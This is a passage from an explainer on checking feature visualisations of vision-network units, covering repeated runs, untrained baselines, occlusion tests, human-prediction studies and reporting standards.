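Ratios such as "three times" need care, because adding 100 to every class score changes the ratio between two scores but leaves the network's probabilities the same. For class outputs, it is better to report the share of photographs that score higher than the picture. The highest value among the photographs also depends on how many we try, so we should report that number too.

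### Repeat the run with other settings

Changing one setting at a time shows which parts of the picture depend on it. A reasonable set of eleven runs per unit might contain five different noise images, half and double the step size, a quarter and four times the number of steps, and a sigmoid or a fixed norm in place of clipping. Halving the step size also halves the distance the image can move, so we might add a run with half the step size and twice the steps.

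We can find leftover starting noise by inverting the noise we start with, swapping bright and dark pixels. This table shows the calculated result for the four-pixel unit, using the strong noise from earlier, a total movement of 0.4 and no clipping.

| Start | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Fourth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.57 | -0.47 |
| Inverted noise | 1.18 | 0.23 | -0.63 | 0.53 |
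| Average of the two results | 0.98 | 0.33 | -0.03 | 0.03 |

The third and fourth pixels change sign, so the pattern there came from the start image. The average of the two runs is exactly the result of starting from flat grey. In a real network the average is only a rough guide, because the two runs follow different gradients.

In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) visualised one channel of a network trained on brain scans, using many combinations of settings. Rotating, shifting or resizing the image during the run left artefacts at its edges, while random crops gave a smoother, strongly zoomed image. Someone who saw only one of these versions could easily mistake its peculiarities for part of the feature.

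Szokalski and Modrzejewski repeated each visualisation with five random seeds. The butterfly shapes of channel 1214 appeared with different seeds, but the noise at the other two stages changed from one seed to the next, which is a good reason not to interpret it.

A pattern that appears in every run may still come from a setting the runs share. If all the runs are long and use clipping, the weak pixels of the four-pixel unit end up black and white every time. If all the runs use scaled waves, every picture will be smooth.

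A pattern that appears in only some runs can still come from the unit. A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars may produce a cat from one starting point and a car from another. *Feature Visualization* uses a term that rewards differences between images. This term can bring out both the cat and the car, but it can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. Discarding every pattern that doesn't recur could lose the cars, so it is better to keep both images and look for cats and cars among the photographs that activate the unit.

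Repeated runs also make it tempting to publish only the best-looking picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran their comparisons with and without one kind of added noise and reported the better result for each feature. They disclose this, and it is reasonable when the aim is to find a readable picture. But readers need to know about the other 19 pictures if someone makes 20 and shows only the clearest.

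### Compare with an untrained network

To find out which patterns the architecture produces without training, we can run the same program on a copy of the network with random weights. The evidence that this check works is only indirect. For example, Muzellec and colleagues found checkerboards in the gradients of untrained networks.

Channel 12 of the untrained copy has no special connection to channel 12 of the trained network, so we should compare the trained unit's picture with pictures from, say, 50 channels in the same layer of the copy. If most of them contain the same grid, the grid isn't evidence of learning, although it may still activate the trained unit. If none of them contains an eye, the eye probably depends on training, but it may not affect how the unit responds to photographs.

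A stricter test uses a network for which we know the answer. Eitel and colleagues took 136,080 slices from brain scans and added artificial lesions to about half of them, using soft-edged discs in one dataset and sharp-edged squares in the other. They trained a small network on each dataset to detect the lesions, and both networks were more than 99% accurate.

In the third layer, one picture from the disc network showed a dense, honeycomb-like pattern of circles, and one from the square network showed repeated, nearly square rectangles. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference in shape most likely came from what they had learned. This is good evidence that activation maximisation can recover a learned pattern. However, the lesions' simple shapes made this an easy case, and the researchers judged the match by eye.

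Another network, trained to tell men's brains from women's, was right 92% of the time, but its pictures were blurry and hard to interpret. Nobody knows what they should look like, so we can't tell whether the visualisation failed or the network uses patterns that we have no words for. All three networks produced zebra-like stripes in the first layer, so stripes there are little evidence of what a network was trained to do.

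### Does the activation fall when the pattern is gone?

The most direct way to test whether the eye in unit A's picture matters is to remove it. Suppose we cover the eye with the average colour of its surroundings, and the activation falls only from 30 to 28. We then restore the eye and smooth away the fine texture across the whole picture. The eye is still easy to recognise, but the activation falls to 3. In this invented example, the unit responds to the texture, and the eye hardly matters.

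If covering the eye had instead lowered the activation to 6, we would have good evidence that something in that area matters. We should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere, because a cover removes more than the eye and adds edges. If a picture contains 20 similar eyes, we need to cover them all, since covering one may have little effect.

Zimmermann used a systematic version of this test on photographs. A program moved a square across each photograph, filled it with the average colour of the hidden pixels, and found the positions where the unit's activation was lowest and highest. The square was 40% as wide as the image, too large to separate an eye from the face around it. As a control, the researchers compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering part of the photograph. The two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the squares didn't seem to disrupt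 the network much in general.

To claim that A detects eyes in photographs, we need to test it on photographs. We could cover the eyes in photographs that activate A strongly, and add eyes to photographs that don't. It also helps to look at photographs from the whole range of activations, because the few that activate A most may all happen to show the same kind of animal.

### Can people predict a unit's response from these images?

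Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing people nine synthetic images that strongly activate a channel and nine that do the opposite. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates the channel. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation, which made the task as easy as possible. In other trials, participants saw photographs as examples instead of synthetic images, or no examples.

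The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 channels of GoogLeNet, and the second had 23 participants and 80 channels. Zimmermann's paper also reports an online repeat of the first experiment with 260 people and fewer channels.

The paper's main experiment, the earlier one with covered photographs, had 323 online participants. The analysis included 50 people for each of the five kinds of help. The table gives the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

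| Experiment | No examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine examples of each kind | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Online repeat | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Covered photographs (Zimmermann) | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images clearly help people choose between photographs, but other photographs help more. In the first experiment, participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and picking channels with especially clear visualisations made little difference.

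Photographs may have an advantage in this task, because the examples and the correct answer are both photographs that activate the channel. A participant can match them by something that often appears alongside the feature, rather than by the feature itself. That kind of match should be less useful in the task with covered photographs, where the photographs lost their lead, although the synthetic images didn't gain one.

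The results with covered photographs were also close to what simple rules achieve. Always choosing the version in which the main object is less covered gives 63% accuracy without looking at any examples. In a pilot with 42 people for their own study, Fel and colleagues found that participants who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of trials, because one of the two squares often covered only background, so they changed where the squares went. Without a comparison group that sees no examples, such a study could attribute correct guesses to the visualisations.

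*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images, even for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That network's synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the idea that its clearer pictures are also more informative. Accuracy with photographs was around 80%, but it fell sharply when participants had to choose between two less extreme photographs.

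Görgün and colleagues compared their method, VITAL, with MACO in a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well an image matched a word or a set of photographs that activate a neuron, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did better, but its objective rewards images for matching photographs. Similarity ratings also don't show that people can predict how the neuron will respond to a new image.

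None of these studies shows which step size or pixel limit makes an image most useful. Borowski and colleagues used version 0.3.8 of Lucid with the 2017 settings and didn't vary them, although they suggest that tuning them for each layer might change the results. Zimmermann's experiment used images made in the same way. *Scale Alone* adjusted its settings for each network, but only so that the images would activate their units comparably well. The accuracies therefore apply to images made in these particular ways, and a TensorFlow image made with 100 clipped steps might give higher or lower accuracy.

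### What should a paper or notebook report?

Papers differ in how much they report. Szokalski and Modrzejewski published a table of their final settings, along with their code, configuration files and random seeds. Eitel and colleagues give the number of steps and the strength of their penalty, but not the step size for the images.

The following table is an example of a sufficient description. The run is invented and belongs to unit A.

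| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3 with TensorFlow's ImageNet weights, and the software versions |
| Layer and unit | mixed3, channel 12, mean over all positions, after the ReLU |
| Preprocessing | 0 to 255 converted to -1 to 1, colours in the order red, green, blue |
| Start image | 299 by 299 pixels, mid-grey plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, seed 7 |
| Divisor | Standard deviation of the whole gradient plus 1e-8 |
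| Steps | 100 steps of 0.01, constant, last image kept |
| Limit on values | Clipped to -1 to 1 after every step |
| Other measures | No blurring, penalties, random shifts or rescaling by frequency |
| Display | Converted back to 0 to 255 without stretching, saved as PNG |
| Activation | 0.1 at the start, 30 at the end, 30 for the saved file |
| Photographs | Highest activation 10 among 50,000 |
| Selection | Five seeds tried, first one shown |

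The description should state the divisor and not just say "normalised gradient", because programs divide by different numbers. If the program stretches the picture, the description should also give the factor. The activation of the saved file is especially useful to readers because they can check it with a single forward pass, without repeating the run.
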